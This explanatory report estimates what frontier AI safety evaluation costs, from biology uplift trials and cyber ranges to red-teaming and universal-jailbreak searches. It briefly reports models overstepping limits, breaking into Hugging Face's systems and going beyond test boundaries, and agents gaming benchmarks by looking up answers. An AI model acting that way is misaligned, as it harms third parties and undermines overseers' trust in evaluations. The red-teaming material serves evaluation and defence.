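# The cost of safety evaluation and how many frontier AI developers it allows

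## What is being paid for when a frontier model is tested for safety?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The company that develops it and outside testers check whether it could help someone do severe harm and whether its safeguards work, both before release and for as long as people use it. These checks take weeks and require money, specialists and computer time. A company that cannot spare these resources may stay out of frontier development or go ahead without the checks.

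Most of the work is dangerous-capability evaluation, red-teaming or third-party auditing. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon or break into a network. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent the use of a model's dangerous abilities, such as refusals, filters and account checks. In a third-party audit, an outside body with access to non-public information examines whether a developer's safety claims are accurate and its practices adequate.

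An outside body that runs one test on one model has done an evaluation. An audit is broader, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that it cover the whole company, including models used only internally, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. An evaluator is anyone outside the company who does an evaluation or an audit.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

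A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the best capability of the day. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it does at least as well as the best models of a year earlier across a wide range of benchmarks, or standardised tests. According to the National Law Review, California's frontier AI law instead covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

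The narrowest recent count is five. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 9 September 2026) estimates the computing power of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, and describes them as five of the top frontier developers, not as all of them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists six signatories to a White House accord on AI: the same five companies or their parents, and the chipmaker Nvidia.

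More developers qualify under the one-year rule. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of models whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was also less than a year behind, but they measured only cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading Chinese AI firms. Adding those six and Amazon to the original five gives twelve developers if all six Chinese firms are within a year, which these measurements do not establish.

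About five developers were at the very front in late 2026, and roughly a dozen were within a year of the front. There is no official list, and Epoch AI has no formal criteria for choosing the companies in its own database. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists a different dozen companies that had published such policies by December 2025. That dozen includes Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic but no Chinese company, so having a safety policy is a poor guide to whether a company is at the frontier.

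### The work on one model, in order

The work starts with threat modelling, before there is a model to test. A developer's staff and outside specialists identify how a model might contribute to severe harm. They pick a domain, such as biological weapons, and write scenarios describing who the attacker is, what steps the attack takes, and where a person without help would get stuck. METR found that the most common scenarios in company policies concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

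Test builders then turn the obstacles into tasks. If experts think that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices, the builders have to write questions about failed experiments, work out the right answers and build software to grade the replies. A collection of such tasks, with its grading software, is called a test suite. The score means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of skilled people on the same test. To get a baseline, the builders have to recruit those people and decide how long they get, what they may look up and how much to pay them for doing well.

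Once a candidate model exists, the capability evaluation can run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a description of current practice by an industry association, sorts these evaluations by depth:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. It is mostly automatic and takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for the specific abilities that experts think an attacker lacks. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something worrying turns up.
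- A threat simulation plays through a large part of an attack. One form is the uplift trial, an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without the model's help.

If a model is plainly weaker than one already judged safe, its developer can run only the benchmarks or skip the assessment altogether. A model near a danger threshold also needs the slower tests. The cost of testing therefore varies a great deal between models, and it is highest for the developers of the most capable ones, because no equally capable model has already been judged safe.

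Much of the effort goes into elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do by using better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. Testers often use a version that seldom refuses, because a refusal hides whether the model has the ability. Using such a version adds the expense of a secure place to run the tests. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that some outside cyber evaluations deliberately lower the safeguards, and that two testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of the test.

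When testers red-team a model's safeguards, they leave the protections on and try to get past them. OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers before launching GPT-4o in 2024. The red-teamers spoke 45 languages between them and had access to successive versions of the model for several months.

Outside assessment overlaps with all of this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outsiders who confirm a developer's results, test the same claim by a different method, or supply expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI also pays for reviews of the methods behind its own tests, and such a review is cheaper to arrange than a new test. Full audits go further, and they cost more when the auditor takes less on trust. They were still uncommon in late 2026, but the six companies in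 the White House accord have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and, as Stan points out, sets no date for finishing an audit.

The developer then writes up the results in a model report, also called a system card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each included some useful details the others lacked. California law now governs some of this reporting, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

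Safety work continues after release. Developers watch for misuse and test again when the product changes, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous, because users discover better prompts and tools than the testers had. A developer that releases a model with open weights cannot see most of its use or take it back, so it has to do more of the checking before release.

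### Fixed and marginal cost

A fixed cost stays the same however many models somebody tests or customers they serve. A marginal cost is the extra cost of testing one more model. If a test suite costs *F* to build and *m* to run on each model, testing *n* models costs *F* + *mn*, or *F*/*n* + *m* per model. The average cost falls towards *m* as *n* grows.

Whether a cost is fixed or marginal depends on who is paying. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory spends $300,000 building a suite of virology tests and $5,000 on each run, and charges developers $20,000 per model. The laboratory's fixed cost is $300,000 and its marginal cost is $5,000 per model. It earns $15,000 per model above the cost of the run, so it breaks even after 20 models. A developer that buys the service has no fixed cost and a marginal cost of $20,000 per model, of which $15,000 goes towards the laboratory's building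 work and profit. A developer that builds the same suite itself and tests three models spends $315,000, or $105,000 per model.

Which costs count as fixed and which as marginal also changes when the question is how many developers there can be. A safety team is a fixed cost to the company that employs it, but every additional developer needs its own team, so for the industry the team is part of the marginal cost of one more developer. Test suites, however, can be shared. If twelve developers each built the virology suite in private, they would spend $3.6 million on construction, compared with $300,000 if they shared one.

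### What triggers each payment

Sorting the work by the event that makes someone pay for it gives four groups.

| Trigger | Work | Type of cost to a developer that does its own testing |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming a frontier developer | Safety policy, first threat models, assessment team, secure test environment | Fixed |
| Building or replacing a test suite | Expert-written tasks, human baselines, grading software | Fixed until the suite wears out |
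| Releasing a model | Elicitation, test runs, red-teaming, outside assessment, model report | Marginal |
| Time passing | Monitoring for misuse, checks for changes in the product, revised threat models | Continuous; grows with use |

The cost in the second row is less fixed than it looks. Once the best models all score near the top of a test, their scores no longer show which is better, and someone has to write a harder test. A suite that lasts for ten releases is close to a true fixed cost, but fast progress shortens the useful life of suites, and one that lasts for a single generation is in effect a cost of that generation.

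Uplift trials and audits fit the table badly because some of the work isn't repeated for each model. The Frontier Model Forum considers large simulation studies too demanding to repeat for every model and suggests running them periodically to measure the risk from AI models in general. The audit that Brundage and colleagues propose combines periodic in-depth reviews of slow-moving things such as governance, reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated checks in between. Charging a whole audit or uplift trial to one model therefore overstates the cost of testing the next one.

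### Money, people, computing power and delay

Dollars are the usual unit, but a developer can have plenty of them and still run short of something else.

Skilled labour is the obvious example of a resource that more money cannot quickly increase. People who can write a good virology test or attack a hardened network take years to train, so in the short term a larger budget may only move them from one employer to another.

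Computing power is easier to buy, though developers do not always receive a bill for it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips. Renters pay a fee for a long test run, and owners give up whatever else they could have used the chips for. Either way, the amount rises with elicitation, because one way to find out what a model can do is to let it work longer on each task.

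Delay is the cost of releasing a model later than the developer otherwise could. Testing can last longer than the delay it causes. GPT-4o's red-teamers had months of access, but they worked on unfinished versions during development, so the launch need not have slipped by months. Developers also shorten the wait by giving a few trusted users access while tests continue. Work that needs the nearly finished model does hold up the launch. For a model close to a danger threshold, a bottleneck assessment can add a couple of weeks.

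These four costs overlap, so simply adding them together would overstate the total. A red-teamer's fee, for example, is already a money cost, and pricing the same hours as labour would count them twice. The hours are still worth recording separately, because they help show whether enough people exist to do the work at any price.

### Where safety evaluation stops and ordinary testing begins

Every developer tests whether its model writes working code, answers correctly and stays online, and would do so even if nobody worried about catastrophe. Any total for the cost of safety evaluation depends on how much of this testing it includes.

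The Frontier Model Forum's account of capability assessments covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors cover much more, including errors that harm a user, theft of user data and addiction to AI. Company policies also differ in scope. In METR's comparison, Meta's policy covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Cohere's includes insecure code and illegally discriminatory outputs, which many software firms would treat as quality problems.

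A reasonable rule is to count only what a developer would not have spent if it believed the model was incapable of severe harm. This includes bioweapons tests, uplift trials and the low-refusal versions of the model that testers use. It mostly excludes general benchmarks, even though safety teams rely on them. For example, developers use scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, to sell their models as well as to watch for autonomous ability. They would have run the benchmark anyway, so only the extra safety analysis counts. Conventional security certification is excluded for the same reason, but testing whether an attacker could steal a dangerous model's weights counts at least in part. Testing safeguards counts too, though the cost of building them is excluded because it pays for protection rather than evaluation.

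The cost of red-teaming is the hardest to divide between commercial and public purposes. A bank that buys a chatbot also wants it to resist manipulation, so the same week of attacks may serve both the bank and the public. An estimate that counts the whole week will be higher than one that counts only the attempts to extract weapons advice.

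## What does it cost to build and run a dangerous-capability evaluation?

Building a large set of expert-written biology questions has cost between about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Running a finished test on one more model often costs less than $3,000 in computing, and sometimes less than a dollar. Most of the cost of building a test is skilled people's time, and builders have to spend much of that money again because many tests now become too easy for new models within months.

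### Writing the tasks

The two building costs come from METR (2026). The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about experiments that have gone wrong, cost an estimated $0.4 million to build. LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research more broadly, cost more.

A rough calculation illustrates where such sums go. Suppose a specialist spends five hours writing each of 300 questions, two colleagues spend an hour each checking it, and three more experts spend half an hour each answering it to supply the human baseline. That is 8.5 hours per question, or 2,550 hours in total. At $100 an hour, the experts would cost $255,000, not including the cost of writing the grading software. These inputs are invented, but half an hour per answer is realistic. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each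 question.

Open-ended tasks take more work because a program can't check the output against a single right answer. PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which a model has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, needed 8,316 grading criteria, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is an average of more than 400 per paper.

### Paying for human baselines

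A human baseline takes half an hour of somebody's time per answer for short questions, and days for long tasks. METR's RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research problems with a limit of eight hours each, and its baseline comes from 71 attempts by human experts. If every attempt took the full eight hours, the 568 hours of expert work would cost about $85,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. Each attempt also needed between one and six H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips. At the $2.50 per chip-hour that Hugging Face uses in its estimates, the hardware would add only $1,420 to $8,520.

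Some attempts don't yield a usable baseline. METR's later suite, HCAST, covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR started with about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks and kept 286. It dropped failures, attempts with problems such as using forbidden AI tools, and attempts at tasks outside its selection. METR also paid participants bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, and recorded screens and sound so staff could check for cheating.

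When no participant completed a task, METR's researchers estimated by hand how long it would take. Test builders will probably have to do this more often as models take on longer tasks. At the same $150 an hour, one attempt at a task that takes an expert a month (160 hours) costs $24,000, and the builders must pay for failed attempts too.

### Running an uplift trial

The largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman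 and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or roughly 22,600 hours in total. They received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing. At an assumed $20 an hour, the wages would have come to about $450,000, a quarter of the trial's cost.

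Much of the rest went toward making the result trustworthy. The two groups worked in separate rooms of a biosafety laboratory, and the organisers blocked AI tools on one group's devices and network. Two couriers carried the samples so that the graders could not tell which group had produced them. Participants could send DNA for sequencing every day and get the results within 24 hours. Trained safety officers supervised the work, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Four people spent more than a year setting up and running the trial, and METR considers the shortage of people who can do this a bigger obstacle to further trials than the money.

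Even so, the trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With 75 people in each group, the trial would have had about a 90% chance of detecting that gap. But so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80% would take about 315 people per group, roughly four times as many as took part. Wages and materials would grow with the group, but the same design and equipment serve any number of participants, so the total cost would rise less than fourfold.

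METR notes that most of the cost is fixed and that giving participants one more model is straightforward. That holds when everyone in the AI group can use every model, as they could here, but the result then applies only to the models as a set. To evaluate its own model alone, a developer would need a separate group of participants.

A study done on computers avoids the cost of a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on screen, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. In the laboratory trial, the best estimate of the benefit on a typical task was 1.4-fold, with a range that included no benefit. The studies measured different things, and Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that some of their control group used AI elsewhere. Still, a developer that ran only the cheaper study might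 judge the risk to be far higher than one that also paid for a laboratory trial.

### Building a hard cyber test

Builders of the hardest cyber tests may have to buy unpublished software flaws as well as pay for labour. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models, for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published, known as zero-days. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said that a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. At those prices, the flaws alone for a test with ten of them would cost $0.5 million to $1 million.

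A published flaw is free, but it may be in the model's training data, or the model may look it up during the test. One frontier developer told Canal not to worry, because its model could search for new flaws by itself. That would save money, but if the model found nothing, the testers would not know whether it had missed a flaw or there was none to find.

Another approach is to build a network and have the model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has experts build these networks, which it calls cyber ranges, as chains of simulated computers, services and weaknesses. The model has to get from one end to the other without human help. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI built it with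 the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in.

Securing a range includes keeping the model inside it. Axios reports that OpenAI's models, acting on their own during a safety test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Before the first run, a laboratory that tests hacking ability therefore needs isolation strong enough to contain a model that is good at hacking.

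### What a run costs

Once the test exists, the cost of the computing is a product of five numbers:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × configurations × tokens per attempt × price per token

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies charge for their models by the token. A configuration is one combination of a model, its settings and its scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools and keeps it working until the task ends.

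The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, has published enough to fill in the formula. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Tasks, attempts and configurations multiplied out to 21,730 attempts. These consumed about 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, so the average attempt used 115,000 tokens at an average price of $16 per million:

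21,730 attempts × 115,000 tokens × $0.000016 per token ≈ $40,000

That is $1.84 per attempt. None of these benchmarks concerns weapons, but the same arithmetic applies to a test that does.

Costs vary widely around the average. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected the evaluation to cost about $20,000. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577, while GPT-5 with another cost $171 and was two percentage points more accurate.

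The number of tokens grows quickly when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task step by step with tools, because the model usually rereads the whole record of its work at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the finished record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 5 million. Many providers charge less for text that the model has already read, which offsets some of the added cost.

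The number of attempts per task is the other large multiplier of cost. An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time, so a single attempt per task gives a noisy score. Hugging Face calculates that eight runs would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. It cites a customer-service test on which agents succeeded 60% of the time in a single run, but only 25% of the time when they had to succeed in all eight runs.

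An attacker may need a model to succeed only once in eight attempts, while a firm that buys a customer-service agent wants it to succeed in all eight. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, testers who run eight attempts have a 34% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. They need 59 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. Ruling out a rare ability is therefore expensive, even when each attempt costs little.

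The formula also leaves out the cost of grading and checking. For PaperBench, a small model graded the replications for $66 a paper. A stronger grader would have cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 for all 20, which is twice the cost of having the model produce the replications. Evaluators also have to check how the agents got their scores. When Kapoor and colleagues searched the agents' logs with an AI tool, they found that some agents had looked up the answers online and that one scaffold had leaked real test examples to the model. They had to discard the results from that scaffold after paying for the runs.

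AISI's Zero Energy range cost far more to build than it does to run. With its cyber safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. At the median price, all 12 would cost about $2,000. Building the range took five months. Even a single engineer on $10,000 a month would have cost $50,000, about 300 times the price of a median attempt, and the true figure must be much higher because the builders included an outside security firm.

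The table lists that attempt alongside some of the costs Hugging Face collected in April 2026. Ranges reflect different models and scaffolds or, for RE-Bench, different numbers of chips.

| Test | What one run covers | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 scientific data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| Zero Energy | One attack on a simulated company network | $168 (median for GPT-6.2 Astra) |
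| RE-Bench | Seven research problems of up to eight hours | $140 to $840 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 programming problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | A set of questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | About $9,500 |

These are the prices that outside evaluators pay. A developer that tests its own model pays for the chips but not for the profit margin included in token prices.

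### Making a test shorter

Evaluators can save money by asking fewer questions. This works very well for static tests, in which the model only answers a fixed list of questions. In 2022, Stanford's HELM benchmark cost up to $10,926 to run on one model. Researchers later found that they could cut the computing it needed by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order.

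Such large cuts are possible because most questions do little to distinguish one model from another. If a share *p* of models answer a question correctly, the variance of their results is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half of them succeed and less than 0.05 when 95% do. A question that nearly every model gets right costs as much to run as any other but adds almost no information. Researchers can also use many models' past answers to estimate how hard each question is, then predict a new model's full score from a small sample of questions. One group used this method, called item response theory, to cut a general-knowledge exam from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

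Removing tasks saves much less on agent tests. They have few tasks to begin with, because each one is laborious to build. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 and SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50. At a success rate of 50%, a score based on 45 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. With only 15 tasks it is 13 points, too much to separate models that are close in ability. Results also vary by chance from one attempt to the next, and removing tasks doesn't shorten those that remain. The best method that Hugging Face reports keeps only tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, and it cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. That would reduce the leaderboard's $40,000 bill to between $11,000 and $20,000, whereas a cut by a factor of 100 to 200 would have reduced it to between $200 and $400.

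For tests like RE-Bench, in which the model being tested has to train other models, there is no general method of shortening at all.

Safety testers may not be able to use even the smaller saving. These methods preserve the ranking of models, but a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know what it can do, regardless of its rank. Keeping only the tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time also removes every task that no agent has yet solved, and a new danger would first appear on those tasks.

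### Dearer at the frontier, cheaper behind it

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk by the researcher Ben Cottier from the early days of reasoning models, described two opposing trends in the cost of testing. On many tasks, reasoning models do better the longer they work before answering, so eliciting their full capabilities takes a lot of computing. Cottier thought that thorough testing at the frontier might cost millions of dollars a year. Meanwhile, the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. At those rates, a result that costs $10,000 today would cost between about $11 and $1,100 a year from now.

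Estimates of how fast prices fall vary too widely to be much use for budgeting, and Cottier was unsure that prices would keep falling that fast. Still, the downward trend is consistent with what testers saw in 2026. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, also broke into Zero Energy in every attempt it completed, but its median attempt cost $429. The newer model did the same for about 60% less. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AISI finding that open-weight models matched the cyber ability of closed models from a few months earlier and were much cheaper to run.

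Both trends make evaluation cheaper for developers slightly behind the frontier. A company a year behind can use existing tests to look for the same abilities at a fraction of what the leader paid.

Attackers benefit from falling prices too. An ability that takes $10,000 of computing to bring out is of little use to most criminals, but they may be able to afford it a year later. A tester who spends only $100 could miss it and leave the developer no time to prepare.

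Spending more on a test does not always raise the model's score, however. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning settings in 36 cases, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. Testers therefore cannot assume that the most expensive setting shows the model at its best, and they have to pay to test several. Outside testers may be unable to do this even if they have the money. Axios reports that they often share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use, and sometimes have only days to work.

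### Replacing tests that models have outgrown

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on VCT questions in the experts' own specialties. Until then, a developer could use a benchmark like VCT to argue that its model knew less than experts did. Afterwards it needed better evidence, which was one reason for Active Site's trial. METR observes that models beat most such benchmarks within months, and considers this a major drawback when comparing the cost of benchmarks with that of a trial.

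Cyber ranges have become outdated just as fast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. A newer version then completed every simulation AISI had at the time, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI responded with a series of harder ranges, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest one the first time AISI tested them on it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote AISI's head, Henry de Zoete. A setup error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the range might have lasted somewhat longer without the error.

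One way builders can slow the ageing of an evaluation is to refresh its contents. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws, OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and the score fell to 39%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the Italian software company noze. Recent flaws cost far less than secret ones, but they count as recent only until developers train the next models on newer data.

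Another is to include tasks that no current model can do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how Irregular, a security company, tested the model on three suites. The model solved 20 of the 22 tasks in the simplest suite, which leaves little room to measure improvement in its successors. The FrontierCyber suite has four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy level, up from 14% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on the hard level, up from 17%. Neither model solved any tasks at the top level, so the suite can still measure improvement in later models.

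A suite that costs *F* to build and lasts *L* years costs *F*/*L* a year, not counting the cost of running it. A $400,000 suite that lasts four years costs $100,000 a year. If it becomes too easy for new models after six months, replacing it at the same price every six months costs $800,000 a year. Replacements may also cost more, since each has to be harder than the one before.

A test that the most capable models have outgrown is still somewhat useful for weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so evaluators can still use the range to tell when an open-weight model reaches the level of GPT-6 Astra. The cost of replacing outgrown tests therefore falls mainly on whoever tests the most capable models.

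An uplift trial's results go out of date sooner than its design. Only about 6% of participants completed the core tasks in Active Site's trial, which leaves plenty of room for better models to show an effect, so another team could use the same design for years. But four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year, with quicker benchmark tests for each model in between. At the price of Active Site's trial, two a year would cost $3.8 million. A team that reuses the design should pay less, but it would still need a laboratory and a new group of novices each time, since participants gain eight weeks of laboratory experience during a trial.

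## What does red-teaming cost, and how much of it is enough?

A benchmark has a fixed set of tasks, so a tester can estimate in advance what a run will cost. Red-teamers search for flaws that may not exist, and nobody knows beforehand how long that will take. Getting past the safeguards in an hour shows that they fail, but finding nothing in a month could mean either that the safeguards are sound or that the red-teamers looked in the wrong places.

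As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent red-teaming attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failed attempts, that limit is 0.3%, but an attacker with a 0.3% success rate would still succeed about 30 times in 10,000 attempts. The rule also assumes that attackers are no better at choosing their attempts than the testers were.

Another reason to be wary of a search that finds nothing is that the AI Security Institute's testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they have examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

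### Expert hours

Red-teamers mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find one, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. At an assumed $150 an hour, that work would cost $900.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI reports that this version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside red-teamers had found and verified. That result covers only known attacks and doesn't show how long it would take to find a new one. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repaired safeguards worked.

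The next release, GPT-5.6, went through several rounds of outside testing. According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's report on the model, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further red-teaming to turn up similar ones.

Better safeguards make each flaw more expensive for red-teamers to find. For some kinds of harmful request, AISI needed 40 times as much expert effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. If a six-hour search became 40 times as long, it would take 240 hours and cost $36,000 at the same rate.

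Developers also need staff to deal with the findings. OpenAI has a rapid-response programme that runs day and night, and Anthropic is creating a team to monitor the channels where people submit jailbreaks. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs.

### Bounties and contests

A bounty shifts the risk of finding nothing from the developer to the searcher. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned a temporary scheme into a permanent, private one. Applicants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial successes.

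If nobody claims a $50,000 bounty, the developer pays no reward but learns little, because it may not know how hard anyone tried. At $150 an hour, $50,000 would pay for about 333 hours of work. But a researcher who expects a 10% chance of winning has an expected reward of $5,000, which justifies only about 33 hours. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak would cost $50,000 to find.

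A contest has a set prize budget. OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize pool for new vulnerabilities in its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). That is ten times the current biology reward, but the pool was for all competitors combined.

### Automated attacks

Programs can try far more attacks than people can. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older GPU, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, the search would have cost about $0.7 million to $1.4 million. A million dollars would pay for about 6,700 hours of expert work at $150 an hour.

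Automation has made each attempt cheap, but not necessarily the whole search, because developers run many more attempts. It hasn't replaced experts either. Before GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI ran its huge automated search, and AISI's experts were still finding universal jailbreaks in the model within hours.

OpenAI has also trained a model, GPT-Red, to find new attacks by practising against other models. Training an attacker like this is largely a fixed cost, since a developer can use it on several models. So far GPT-Red is strongest at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. It therefore covers only part of what human red-teamers look for.

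### The price of breaking four models

The most detailed public cost estimates come from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak in each of four leading models. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

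The team tested each candidate on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A candidate counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. Testing every candidate on every request and model would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the team started with eight requests per domain, or 240,000 attempts in all, and gave the longer tests only to candidates that succeeded on at least half of those requests.

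| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-designed candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The two low prices are the average cost per jailbreak found. They imply that the random search cost a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Any frontier developer could afford to repeat a search of that size for every release.

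The expert's candidates succeeded 12 times as often as random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. However, both methods revealed the same weak spots, with a correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains. A developer can therefore use a cheap random search to find the weak domains and spend its experts' time there.

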